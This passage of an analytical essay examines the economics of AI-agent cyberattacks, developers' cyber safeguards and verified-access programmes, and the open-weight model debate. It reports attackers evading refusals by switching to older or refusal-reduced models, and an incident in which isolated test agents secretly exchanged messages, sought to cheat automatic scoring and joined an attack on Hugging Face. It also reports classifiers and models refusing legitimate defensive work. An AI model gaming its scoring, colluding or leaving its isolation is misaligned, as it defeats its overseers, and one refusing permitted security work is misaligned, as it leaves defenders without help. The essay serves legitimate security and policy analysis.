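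Other thefts of AI access have been much larger. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, accidentally exposed a key in March, and attackers used it to run up $600,000 worth of credits, according to The Stack. That is more than 30 times Sela's highest estimate for the whole card-theft campaign. METR had free access to the models, so the developers bore the cost and METR received no bill that could have alerted it to the theft. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* also describes a separate attempt on METR in May by hackers who were apparently seeking profit and may have wanted access to frontier models.

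Some thieves sell the access instead of using it. Unit 42 investigated cases in which attackers added stolen keys to a "transfer station", a service that resells AI use, within minutes of finding them. The victims' charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. Okta studied the trade in AI keys and login sessions, much of it supplied by infostealers, programs that copy saved credentials from infected computers. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026) reports that such programs have also captured active Claude sessions, which can leave individual users with extra charges too.

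The victim's bill for a stolen account may overstate the thief's gain, because a buyer of stolen access presumably expects a discount, and a thief who pays nothing may waste tokens that a paying customer would not. But for an operator with a working stolen account, the price of tokens has almost no bearing on which companies to attack. The operator is limited by how soon somebody notices the use and cuts it off.

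### When an attack pays

Suppose each attempt costs *C*, succeeds with probability *p*, and brings in *G* if it succeeds. Attacks are profitable on average when *p* × *G* is greater than *C*, so a successful breach has to bring in more than *C* divided by *p*. That threshold is the cost per breach, provided *C* includes all costs and not only tokens. NorForge's $50 is therefore the least an average breach would have to earn to cover its AI bill.

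Selling the data costs something as well, but only after a success. If that cost is *S*, the condition becomes:

*p* × (*G* − *S*) > *C*

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A skilled person can attack a small shop for $600 in labour and other costs, with a 10% chance of success. An agent can attack the same shop for $10, including servers and a few minutes of the operator's time, with a 5% chance of success. If either attack succeeds, sorting and selling the stolen data costs another $300.

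| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each attempt | $600 | $10 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 5% |
| Cost of the attempts behind one success | $6,000 | $200 |
| Cost of selling the data | $300 | $300 |
| Least a success must bring in | $6,300 | $500 |

A human attacker would lose $530 on average by attacking a shop whose data would sell for $1,000. With the agent, the same attack makes an average profit of $25. The agent is only half as good at breaking in, but its lower cost makes the shop worth attacking.

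Even if the attempts were free, nobody would make money from a shop whose data sold for less than $300. If the $10 figure left something out and each of the agent's attempts really cost $100, a success would have to bring in $2,300, so the $1,000 shop would no longer be worth attacking. Costs missing from the public figures could therefore determine whether attacking the smallest organisations is profitable, though even a tenfold error leaves the agent's threshold well below the person's.

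Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois told Forlini that cheap agents had fundamentally changed "the economics of exploitation", citing the $50 figure. He is probably right that attacks now cost less, since the true figure could be several times $50 and still be far less than a day of a skilled person's labour. But a profitable attack may still not happen, because an operator has limited time to follow up break-ins and will spend it on the ones that pay best. An operator with more break-ins than they can follow up may ignore a small shop that would have returned a modest profit.

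### Attacks that scale

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley gave an influential account of why so many poorly protected people escape harm. He distinguished scalable attacks from targeted ones. The cost of a scalable attack, such as a mass phishing email, hardly depends on how many people the attacker tries. A targeted attack, such as one that involves studying a company's network for a week, requires effort for each victim. Because targeted attackers reach far fewer victims, they need ones who are worth much more than average and can be recognised in advance. They leave everyone else alone because attacking them isn't worth the effort.

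Agents weaken this protection. Cairn chose a different route into most of Gambit's victims, individual effort that Herley thought only valuable targets would attract, but the attacks cost only a few dollars to a few tens of dollars per company. Such attacks are still not fully scalable in Herley's sense, because the total cost grows with each additional target. They fall between his two types, with most of the tailoring of a targeted attack but a cost much closer to that of a mass attack.

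The attackers still choose targets by value. SOCRadar's operator could have run Strix against all 188 merchants for about $600, at an average of about $3 per scan, but scanned only payment and affiliate providers. At that price, the AI bill is unlikely to be the reason. The operator was probably saving time, or looking for a haul large enough to be worth selling.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), which Herley wrote with Dinei Florêncio, adds that an attacker who can't tell good targets from bad has to make a profit on average across everyone attacked. If the average is a loss, the attack doesn't happen, and even the targets that would have been profitable escape. Gambit's operator, whose known database thefts came from two companies, could afford so many failures only because each one was cheap. Organisations with valuable data may therefore be losing some of the protection they had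 from being hard to distinguish from less valuable targets.

### Mass attacks before AI

Some smaller online shops were already financially viable targets before these agents existed. Cross attributes to NorForge the claim that the agents make such shops viable for the first time, which is wrong as a general statement. In September 2020, the security company Sansec reported that an automated campaign had put skimmers on about 2,000 shops in a few days. The shops all ran the same outdated software. Sansec thought the attacker might have used an attack method then on sale for $5,000. If so, the purchase cost about $2.50 per shop, far less than NorForge's $50 per breach.

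The trade in stolen cards was also already large without agents. Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* (2025) found a record number of new skimmer infections in 2024 and counted 269 million stolen cards that criminals had posted for sale or given away that year. The hauls that Gambit and SOCRadar found total about 1.3 million cards, roughly 0.5% of that number.

Cheap attacks are not new, and some older ones were cheaper. The older attacks were cheap because the attacker found one method and repeated it against everyone with the same weakness. The method did not work against a shop that ran different software or had installed the patch. Guessing passwords in bulk has a similar limit. It worked in the FortiGate campaign because the passwords were weak, but it produced no recorded login in SOCRadar's case.

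An agent can look for whatever weakness a particular company has. This puts at risk organisations that had no common flaw and were too small for a skilled intruder to study individually. Fixing the shared flaw would have stopped the 2020 attack everywhere, but an agent that finds one route closed can search for another. A more accurate version of NorForge's claim would be that attacks tailored to individual small shops have become affordable.

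No one can yet say how many organisations fall into this group. To find out, researchers would have to compare the agents' victims with those of conventional mass attacks from the same period, and check which of the agents' victims a standard scanning program would also have found. None of the three investigations did this. Older tools could have found some of the weaknesses that ThreatRoundup lists, such as default settings and trivial passwords.

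### The difficulty of cashing out

Cheaper break-ins increase a criminal's income only if the criminal can sell more of what they steal. Florêncio and Herley made this point about bank passwords in *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012). They argued that thieves had plenty of passwords but too few money mules, the people who receive stolen funds and pass them on, so stealing more passwords would not have helped them much.

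The evidence from 2026 is consistent with a similar shortage. SOCRadar had not seen cards from the operator it investigated on sale, and Reuters could not establish how much data AIA0001 had taken from its victims. Only 11% of the hundreds of passwords and keys that NorForge found on the open panels passed an automated validity check. The tool may have been unable to test some of the others, but a buyer would have the same difficulty. None of the investigators has published an income for any of the three card-theft operations, so it is not publicly known whether they made a profit.

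Criminals need to test stolen cards because banks cancel them. *Carding service Jerry’s Store leak exposes 345,000 stolen payment cards* (Paganini, 2026) describes a service that apparently checked whether cards still worked before criminals resold or used them. The service was exposed because it left open a server built with AI assistance. The 2025 edition of Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* found such support services operating on an industrial scale. These services make cashing out easier, but they presumably charge for it.

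If many operators steal cards with agents, the larger supply should also lower the price of each card, and *G* in the break-even condition will fall. In Mastercard's account of Recorded Future's findings, Beller writes that exposure of the data that payment fraudsters use had flatlined in the previous year, so there was no general shortage for the agents to fill.

The difficulty of selling stolen data limits what criminals can earn more than it limits the harm to victims. A shop has to remove an intruder whether or not the stolen cards sell, and the intruder may have accidentally destroyed its data. This difficulty also varies with what the thief takes. A thief who wants to use stolen AI access doesn't need a buyer, which may help explain why attackers targeted OpenCode and METR. An extortionist doesn't need a buyer either, but has to persuade the victim to pay.

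### Cheaper defence

Defenders can buy the same models, and a company can scan its own website for about what Gambit's operator paid to scan it. AI is also finding flaws in widely used software. OODA Loop's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* reports that Claude Mythos had already found thousands of weaknesses in popular browsers and operating systems when Anthropic revealed it in April 2026. Spending on shared software is good value because a repair to a browser can protect millions of people.

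But after finding a possible weakness, a defender still has to decide whether it is real, repair it without breaking the website, and install the repair. A small shop with no technical staff may get little from a cheap scan that lists problems. An attacker may need only one working weakness. JadePuffer's agent got in through an old, publicly known flaw, so the cost of discovering it was not the owner's problem.

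The shop may also have too little reason to act, which cheaper tools alone will not correct. Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that security often fails because the people who could prevent an attack do not bear most of the losses. In card theft, for example, a payment firm decides how carefully to store card numbers, but much of the fraud falls on banks and cardholders.

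The break-even condition suggests that as AI gets cheaper, reducing what there is to steal will be more effective than making the agent work harder. On NorForge's estimate, a measure that doubles the agent's work raises the cost of an attempt from $5 to $10, which won't deter a thief who expects thousands of dollars from a success. ThreatRoundup advises payment firms never to keep cards' security codes after a payment has gone through. The operator in SOCRadar's case nevertheless obtained many cards with their codes. Without the codes, those cards would have been harder to use, whatever the break-in cost.

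## How developers' safeguards slow attackers, and what they cost defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI try to make attacks harder by using several overlapping safeguards to refuse service to attackers. These have pushed some criminals onto older or weaker models, but the known campaigns mostly continued. The safeguards have also blocked a lot of legitimate security work, including part of one company's response to an intrusion in July 2026.

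### What each safeguard can see

The most basic safeguard is training the model to refuse certain requests. A model trained this way will tend to refuse them in any product that uses it, but it can respond only to the text it receives. GTG-1002's harness gave each instance of Claude a separate technical task, so each instance may have received information about only part of the operation. Stricter training can also block legitimate work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the safety report that accompanies the model) describes tests of cyber requests in Claude Code. Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but it also refused more legitimate ones.

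Classifiers can stop a request even when the model would have answered it. According to AppSec Santa (2026), a site about software security, Anthropic's Opus models first included them in Opus 4.7, launched on 16 April 2026. In the later Opus 5 they work in two stages, according to NeuralTrust, which sells similar products. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes suspicious conversations to a second classifier, a language model that examines them more closely. Checking all traffic is presumably practical because the probe takes little compute.

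Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divides what the classifiers block into two categories. The first is prohibited use, such as writing ransomware or copying data out of a network in bulk, which has little or no defensive purpose. Customers can't get these blocks lifted through the ordinary application form. The second is high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, and approved customers can have those blocks relaxed.

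A classifier that checks one conversation at a time can miss a pattern spread over hundreds. Investigators can review an account's behaviour over a longer period and ban the account. Guru and colleagues found that the riskiest users often seemed ordinary in the type and number of techniques they asked for, so Anthropic is developing ways to detect long chains of autonomous action instead. But investigation is slow. GTG-1002 was active for up to two weeks before Anthropic detected it, while AIA0001's successful break-ins typically took less than a day.

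A ban also applies to an account rather than a person. The OALABS attacker, for example, could have switched to another stolen copy of Claude after a ban. When requests come through a model router, the developer may know even less about who is sending them.

Developers can avoid the problem of recognising bad requests by restricting who can use a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) puts the number of organisations at about 40. Anthropic still monitored these partners with probes, according to *Section 3*, a summary of part of the model's system card. The restriction also gave Anthropic time to study what the model could do and design safeguards before a wider release.

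Anthropic later released a new model of this strength in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and blocks high-risk cyber work, while Claude Mythos 5 is for a limited group and has the relevant blocks removed. In August, OpenAI delayed its Astra model because safety tests had shown critical hacking abilities.

These restrictions delay attackers, but perhaps not for long. The open-weight model Kimi K3 completed AISI's best-known simulated network about three months after Mythos Preview first did, though less reliably.

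Finally, developers share information about attackers with governments, security companies and each other's investigators, because one developer may see only part of a campaign. Straiker's *CARLIY0S* describes a criminal group, CyberCartel, that used Grok, Kimi and Claude models against Latin American banks. None of the three developers could have reconstructed the whole operation from its own records. Shared traces such as server addresses go out of date quickly.

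### How much the safeguards slowed known attackers

Five of the campaigns described earlier offer some evidence of what happened when an attacker met a refusal.

| Case | Safeguard encountered | What the operator did | Visible cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| OALABS | Ten formal blocks in more than 1,000 sessions | Carried on with the same models | Very little |
| Zhuhai operator | OpenAI refused requests and disabled an account | Relied on DeepSeek | Unclear |
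| Gambit card thefts | Newer Claude models refused | Used an older Claude model, with DeepSeek and GLM | Lost several months of improvements to Claude |
| BOSSAI | Commercial models mostly refused to attack | Ran local models without safety training | Frequent mistakes and too little computing power |
| Payment firms | DeepSeek's model questioned the job once | Moved the last four runs to another version | None |

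Gambit's case is the clearest example of an operator falling back on an older model. Sela identifies that model as Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which was the last Opus model before Anthropic added real-time classifiers. The timing suggests that the classifiers caused the newer models' refusals, although better training could also explain them.

By mid-September the operator was therefore relying on a version of Claude that was about seven months old, a real disadvantage when models improve so quickly. The agents still compromised at least 27 companies in six days. Chinese models did the scanning and the break-ins, so the refusals affected only the part of the campaign that ran on Claude.

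The case also shows that Anthropic's stronger safeguards on new models do little to stop people who can still use an older one. Anthropic could add the same checks to its older models or withdraw them sooner, though this would cause some inconvenience to customers whose products depend on them. Even that might have had a limited effect here. A refusal can set attackers back by at most the difference in capability between the model that refuses and the best one they can still use, and GLM-5.2 had roughly matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks by June.

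The Zhuhai operator's reliance on DeepSeek is harder to interpret. Unit 42 judged that Western developers' controls had "likely" made their models less useful for autonomous attacks, and that this had probably led the operator to choose the most permissive model. The evidence for Claude is thin, because the recovered history contains ten entries over three sessions, all of them setup or connection tests, and does not show the operator asking Claude to attack anything.

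The evidence about OpenAI is much better. OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. After continued attempts, and before Unit 42 had shared its findings, OpenAI's systems flagged and disabled an account that the company believes belonged to the campaign. These safeguards worked as intended, but the operator carried on with another developer's model.

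The operator might have chosen DeepSeek anyway, because its model was much cheaper than Claude. It is also unclear whether a Western model would have got past the settings that stopped the agent.

In the payment case, the operator moved the last four of the 28 runs to a version of DeepSeek described as "refusal-reduced". It is not clear that a refusal prompted the move. ThreatRoundup reports that the agent questioned the job once and then carried on. The operator may have switched as a precaution or to compare models. The known bill covers only the other 24 runs, probably because the operator reached the new version through a different service.

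BOSSAI provides the best evidence that refusals can make an attacker less capable. The attacking agents ran on weak, error-prone local models and might well have done more damage with a frontier model.

The cases show both safeguards working and attackers changing supplier. A refusal that makes a criminal use a worse model is still useful, even if the criminal's next attack succeeds. In Gambit's case, the effect was equivalent to several months of progress in one of the models. In the OALABS case it was negligible, though that attacker was using models released before Anthropic introduced its classifiers.

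These cases probably understate how many people safeguards deter. A beginner who gave up after being refused would leave no server of stolen data for anyone to find. Developers have records of refused requests, but they cannot easily tell which of those users went elsewhere.

Broader evidence about which models attackers choose is mixed. *2026 AI Threat Landscape* (2026), by the threat intelligence company KELA, describes criminals moving from restricted frontier models to open-weight ones they run themselves. But most of the hackers whose logs Talos studied were using closed models, and Axios reports that they easily got round the safeguards. Both could be true of different groups. Talos's logs came mostly from well-known commercial assistants, so it would have been less likely to find criminals who had already stopped using them.

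### Telling a tester from a thief

A penetration tester and a thief may both ask an agent to find a weakness in a company's website and confirm that the weakness can be exploited. A classifier has no access to the tester's contract, so it can only estimate whether the request is legitimate from the wording, the surrounding conversation and the kind of work involved.

Soon after Anthropic introduced its classifiers, security professionals began to report that the classifiers were blocking legitimate requests. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code about new configuration options in Git, a widely used tool for managing program code, and having the request blocked. AppSec Santa describes a block during work on a worm, a program that spreads by itself, which was designed to attack Claude Code. The blocked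 question was about which of the user's files the worm examined and where it sent what it found, which a defender would need to know to protect Claude Code's users.

False alarms are hard to avoid because so few requests come from criminals. Suppose that one security request in 1,000 is criminal, and that a classifier blocks 95% of criminal requests and 2% of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 95 criminal ones and about 2,000 legitimate ones. More than 95% of the blocked requests would be legitimate, even though the classifier is accurate by most standards. Reducing false alarms by 85% would still leave about 300, or about three for every criminal request blocked.

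Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports Anthropic's claim that the classifiers for Opus 5 would trigger 85% less often. Their trigger rate on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. This should make the model much less annoying to use. These figures do not measure how many real attacks the classifiers still catch, which could also have fallen.

Part of the improvement came from a rule change. Opus 5 lets anyone look for weaknesses in source code, the text programmers write, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually sell software. The reasoning is that developers have their own source code, while someone studying a compiled program more often wants to attack it.

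This rule of thumb is sensible, but it can misjudge both attackers and defenders. Attackers can read the source code of any open-source program, and defenders often have to examine compiled programs because malware rarely comes with its source code. OpenAI treats work on compiled programs as a reason to vet the user. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, the ability to analyse compiled software was one of the main additions in the version OpenAI offered to approved defenders.

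### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-known case of safeguards obstructing a defender happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An intruder got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets, collected login credentials and spread through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to autonomous agents, but the company could not identify which model they used.

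To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face wanted an AI model to analyse the attackers' log of more than 17,000 events. The log was full of real attack commands, and the commercial models the company tried first would not process them. Fortune (2026) identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which in Hugging Face's words "refused a large part of that work". The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally have expected the work to take days.

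Hugging Face called this an "asymmetry problem", because its attacker was not bound by any usage policy while its own staff ran into the safeguards of hosted models. It advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Using a private model also avoids sending the stolen passwords in the log to an outside provider. But Hugging Face added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

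The intruders were AI agents run by OpenAI, not criminals. OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could build working attacks. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had discovered a way to exchange messages. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat the automatic scoring. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked.

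The incident is therefore poor evidence about whether criminals can defeat the safeguards on public models. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe, which implies that they were not active in this test. However, OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards, and detecting an attack does not guarantee stopping it in time.

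The incident is much better evidence of how safeguards hinder defenders, because that does not depend on who sent the agents. Hugging Face lost the use of some of the best models available for the job while it was under attack. The harm this did is less certain, because the company does not say how much time it lost in switching models. It also had staff who could set up a large open-weight model at short notice, which most companies would have found much harder.

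Critics of the American developers soon cited the case. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and crypto, said he saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would perform (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also pointed to 15 critical security bugs that Kimi K3 had fixed after models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused.

This argument is strong for work like analysing a log, which GLM-5.2 did well enough. Refusing such work gives almost no protection, because attackers can use GLM-5.2 too. The argument is weaker for the hardest offensive work. In the official tests published that month, leading American models were far better than Kimi K3 at building attack code, so restricting them still denied criminals some capability.

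### Verified access as the developers' reply

Developers' main response is verified access, which places fewer restrictions on vetted security professionals than on the public. They check who the user is because the request alone is often not enough to tell whether the work is legitimate.

In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot, alongside stronger safeguards for users outside it. By April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, whereas Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. OpenAI offered approved users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, and in May *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

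In August OpenAI divided Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how each version of the model responded to requests for advanced security work, including developing attack chains.

| Version | Who could use it | Advanced requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards | Daybreak Blue | 2% |
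| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95% |

Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference to these requests, so the model's own training must have caused nearly all the refusals. A defender in the lower tier therefore gained very little for this kind of work. But the test covered only advanced requests, and the lower tier may help more with everyday tasks that classifiers wrongly interrupt.

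Anthropic now has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out in detail.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming weaknesses | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, developing attack tools | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
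| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Anthropic still bans extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities in every tier. It also warns that approved users may still have some work refused or blocked even when their tier allows it.

Defense Access would now cover the kind of analysis that Hugging Face needed. But two days is a long wait for a company with an intruder in its network, and the agents at Hugging Face did most of their damage within a weekend. Verification helps in an emergency only if the company has applied beforehand, and a small firm that has never been attacked may not know to apply.

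Small testing businesses face greater obstacles. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, which does not include penetration tests, so freelance testers can't get approval for their main work. A small firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least two testers with offensive security certificates, a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and recent evidence of work for clients. These requirements rule out most one-person firms and anyone just starting out.

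Red Team Access also requires company-controlled devices, background checks and limits on outgoing network traffic. A large consultancy probably has all of these already. Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems, so a firm that tests other people's networks has to apply separately for each service it offers.

Some organisations may be refused access for reasons they cannot change. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that the applicant could be forced to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access, which may make that tier less attractive to defenders in other countries.

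Customers who use a model through another company's product can also have trouble getting past its blocks. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, a customer describes being unable to get past Claude's. On its form, Anthropic told the customer to apply through Cursor, but Cursor did not yet offer a way to apply. Anthropic has since opened two of its programme's tiers to customers of outside platforms that support the programme.

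Small organisations may get more benefit indirectly. OpenAI lets companies such as Accenture, IBM and Cisco build its cyber models into products and services for their customers. Anthropic lets approved firms use Claude to do security work for clients, provided the firm's staff run the model and check the results. A shop with no technical staff is unlikely to apply for verified access itself, but it might buy a service from a company that has it.

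Verification can't establish what a person intends. The Zhuhai operator claimed to be a security researcher and maintained a public tool for tracking software flaws, so at least part of an application for verification would have been true. Having to prove their identity should still deter some criminals, because it makes them easier to trace.

A verified account is also more valuable to steal than an ordinary one. KELA counted more than 49,700 active login sessions for AI services on criminal markets, which thieves can use to get in without passing the usual login checks. Anthropic's security requirements are partly a response to this risk. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login and will no longer accept long-lived API keys.

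## Why open-weight models are hard to police

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor or cut off anyone who runs a private copy. But many criminals rent open-weight models from companies that keep customer accounts and take payments, so how hard this use is to police depends largely on where the model runs.

### What a release involves

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. The developer of an open-weight model uploads them, usually to a site such as Hugging Face, under a licence that sets the terms of use. Anyone can then copy the files and run the model with free software. The largest models take up hundreds of gigabytes and need several data-centre chips to run at a useful speed, which many people rent rather than buy.

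A developer that regrets releasing a model can delete its own files, but the copies on other people's machines keep working. As the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) points out in a joint report on Chinese models, someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that do not disclose its origin. The history of ARTEX, an attack framework rather than a model, suggests that withdrawing a release achieves little. After its developer took down the code, new control panels appeared much faster than before.

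When someone runs a private copy of a model, the developer also has no account to ban and no logs to inspect. Nobody could repeat Anthropic's study of banned accounts for these users. If criminals are moving to models they run themselves, as KELA reports, fewer of them will appear in the public record.

Refusals offer little protection once someone has the weights. A model's tendency to refuse is stored in its weights along with its other abilities, so anyone who can change the weights can weaken it. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that this costs a few thousand dollars in computing, less than Gambit's operator spent on tokens. Only one person has to pay, because that person can publish the altered model for everyone else. The "refusal-reduced" version of DeepSeek that appeared in the payment-firm thefts may have been made this way. However, removing refusals doesn't make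 a model more capable, as the errors of BOSSAI's agents showed.

Copies also spread across borders. The developer may be in China, the download site in the United States, the rented computer in a third country and the operator in a fourth. A law in any one of these countries covers only part of the operation. In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) noted that downloadable weights could make such a ban nearly impossible to enforce.

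### Rented models and the accounts behind them

Most of the documented attackers who used open-weight models did not take advantage of this freedom.

| Case | How the operator reached the model | Who had a customer record |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuhai operator | DeepSeek's own service | DeepSeek |
| Gambit card thefts | A model router | The router |
| Payment firms | The same router, then probably another service for the last four runs | The router and perhaps a second company |
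| BOSSAI | Private copies without safety training | No model provider, though possibly a server company |

The last entry is uncertain because Acronis described the attacking models as local, while Taiwanese investigators said the hackers had built the system on rented servers abroad. If the models ran on those servers, the hackers were paying customers of a hosting company, even though this is the one case without a model provider.

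A router may be better placed than any developer to recognise an attack, because it handles one customer's requests to several developers. In Gambit's case, Anthropic could have seen at most the work done with Claude, and the Chinese developers only the scanning and break-ins. The router may have carried all of this traffic, depending on how the operator had connected the three harnesses, and an account on it spent about $7,000 in four weeks.

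A criminal who switched from a rented model to a private copy would lose DeepSeek's discount for repeated text, which is available only through a shared service and kept the scans of payment firms so cheap. They would also have to pay for enough hardware to run the model, and BOSSAI's operator didn't have enough. Pushing criminals off rented services would therefore raise their costs, though it could not stop them altogether.

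### The dispute over restrictions

In a July 2026 statement of Anthropic's position, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he argued that once models are capable enough to help with cyberattacks or biological attacks, open-weight models may pose a higher risk than closed ones, because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply and nobody can withdraw a release.

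Amodei nevertheless rejects a ban. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent misuse, because the criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asks instead for tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Forlini reported that Amodei had said government restrictions on the distribution and use of open models may be necessary, which goes further than Amodei's own text. The difference may be smaller in practice, because mandatory testing can protect the public only if someone has the power to delay or stop the release of a model that fails.

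The main statement on the other side is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from technology companies. According to Fortune (2026), 25 companies had signed it when Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared it on 24 July. A later version has more than 200 names. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need models of comparable ability, and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models and develop safeguards for them. They also want customers to be able to control their own data and avoid depending on a few suppliers, any of which could be breached or fail.

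Several of the signatories work on computer security. One is Palo Alto Networks, whose Unit 42 researchers documented the Zhuhai operator's use of DeepSeek in attacks, so a company that has studied criminal use of these models closely does not necessarily favour restricting them.

Amodei agrees with much of the letter, but he doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers and thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccine takes years. This example is weaker support for restrictions aimed at computer crime, because a software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days. Many system owners, however, leave known flaws unpatched for much longer, as the victim of JadePuffer's first break-in did.

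Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that developers of closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. On the other side, Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power. OpenAI is hard to place on either side because Axios reported its warnings to policymakers two days before the date of the letter, which now lists OpenAI as a signatory.

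The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but expects restrictions to favour large AI companies without keeping advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers. It also notes that open models have legitimate professional uses, including authorised security testing. These models matter to freelance testers who cannot get Anthropic's approval for penetration tests and may have few other options.

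### How much harm open weights add

Both camps accept that a release is irreversible. They disagree about how much harm it adds, given that criminals misuse closed models too. The added harm is the harm from attacks that would have failed, or never happened, if attackers had had only closed models and older tools.

The public record suggests that this extra harm has been modest so far. The extortion of 17 organisations, GTG-1002's espionage and the 14 break-ins in the OALABS case all relied on closed models. AIA0001's campaign appeared to combine DeepSeek with Claude Code, according to Claims Journal, so it is unclear whether losing either one would have stopped the attacks.

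Attackers who used open-weight models often didn't need the weights to be public. The Zhuhai operator used DeepSeek's own service, which DeepSeek could have offered just as cheaply and permissively if it had kept the weights secret. The same may be true of much of the card theft, depending on which company ran the models behind the router. Discussions of "open-weight misuse" tend to treat public weights and cheap services that refuse little as one problem, but rules about publishing weights would affect only the first.

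Open weights clearly mattered to BOSSAI's operator, who needed models without safety training. They may also have mattered in the last four scans of payment firms, which used the altered DeepSeek model. Neither case shows that open weights gave a criminal near-frontier ability.

The extra harm is likely to grow. As closed services become better at stopping attackers, open weights will account for more of what attackers can still use. Anthropic can retire an old version of Claude, but criminals can keep using a capable open model indefinitely. The open models available to them are also improving. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's September finding that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete attack code at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous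 for general release.

If that comparison holds in real attacks, Anthropic's restriction gave defenders about five more months. The same release gave defenders a strong model they could use without anyone's permission, as Hugging Face did with an earlier Zhipu model in July. Which effect is larger for an organisation probably depends on whether it has staff who can use such a model.

### Testing, training and other controls

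Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because it is the last chance to change the outcome. Testers would have to examine the model as criminals might use it, with its refusals removed and a good harness around it. Even if the model passed, a better harness could later make it more dangerous, when its developer could no longer do anything about it. Amodei adds that testing would have to be global to be effective, which requires the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. China's interest in preventing card theft abroad is less obvious.

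Researchers have also tried to train models so that their safeguards survive changes to the model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported a method that withstood hundreds of steps of further training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) then examined methods of this kind and found that small changes to the test conditions could make a seemingly durable safeguard fail.

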